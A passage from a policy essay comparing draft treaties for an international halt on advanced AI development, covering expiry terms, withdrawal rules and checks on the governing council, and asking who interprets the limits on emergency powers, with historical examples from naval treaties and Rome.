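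A fixed expiry date may be unsafe. Finke points out that developers who expected a halt to end could spend its final years preparing to expand, and that everyone with an interest in the outcome would know when to lobby. Japan made similar preparations under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and which any member could end for all of them with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, after its navy had already asked for designs for what became the largest battleships ever built.

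A halt with no end date avoids that rush but could become entrenched. Besides expert consensus, Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their restrictions, including many years of success in solving problems in aligning AI with human aims, strong controls on misuse and a global AI project under international monitoring. They add that leaders may want to require progress on unemployment and concentrated power. Each extra condition is understandable, but together they could keep a halt in force long after the danger of extinction had passed, which would violate Rossiter's conditions. Scher and colleagues say that leaders could always decide later that a shorter halt was enough, but under the proposed rules either the United States or China could veto that decision.

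Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Under Finke's terms an extension needs agreement, so a government that wants to resume development can get its way by waiting, whereas the terms of Scher and colleagues give that advantage to a government that wants the halt to continue. In the invented law above, a deadlock would leave the ban in place without the special powers, which lowers the risk of abuse but makes cheating easier.

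The drafts also differ in how they treat a departing member. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier proposal, would let a state leave on six months' notice if it explained what extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Finke suggests four months, the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre, so that members could respond before an outsider overtook them. Scher and colleagues would require a year's notice and use it to confirm that the departing state can no longer build dangerous AI. Because that state would lose its large chip clusters and remain open to attack, leaving the agreement would not free it from the halt. They acknowledge that this goes further than the exit terms they readily found in past treaties.

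Restrictions on withdrawal make sense to the planners, since one departure could restart the race. But a right to leave is also a check on the people who run an agreement. If the Executive Council began to abuse its position, a smaller country could not protect itself by withdrawing. A better compromise might be to keep withdrawal hard but make it easy to remove the council's officials, for instance by letting a majority of all members dismiss the Director-General, which only the council can do in the current draft.

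### Who interprets the limits?

A president who wants to keep an emergency power can usually find a lawyer to argue that the limits do not apply. Ackerman raises this objection himself, remarking that "lawyers are cheap", and concludes that a definition of "emergency" is of little use unless other people have to vote on whether a situation meets it.

This also partly answers Schmitt. He was right that nobody can list every emergency in advance, but a law can specify who decides and when the decision expires without such a list. Officials can dispute whether a measure is necessary much more easily than whether 60 senators voted for it or whether fourteen days have passed. A ruler can still ignore the vote or the deadline, but then soldiers, officials and judges can see that he is breaking the law, and some of them may refuse to help.

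Courts can enforce such rules more easily than they can second-guess a claim about national security. But they act slowly and only when someone sues. Writing about financial emergencies in *Clarity Before Crisis*, Menon (2026) argues that judges are no substitute for careful design by Congress. Independent review would be even weaker under a halt treaty if its governing council also judged whether its own members had used force properly, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

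Rome's six-month limit lasted only until someone had an army that would help him break it. Sulla's soldiers marched on the city with him because they expected him to reward them. AI systems that did the work of soldiers and officials could give a modern leader the same power to ignore legal limits, however well Congress had written them. Winter and Bullock suggest that governments should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. It would be difficult to test whether a system meets that standard, since developers still struggle to predict what their systems will do, and someone would have to tell the systems what the law is. But without some such safeguard, the limits would depend on the goodwill of whoever gave the AI its orders.
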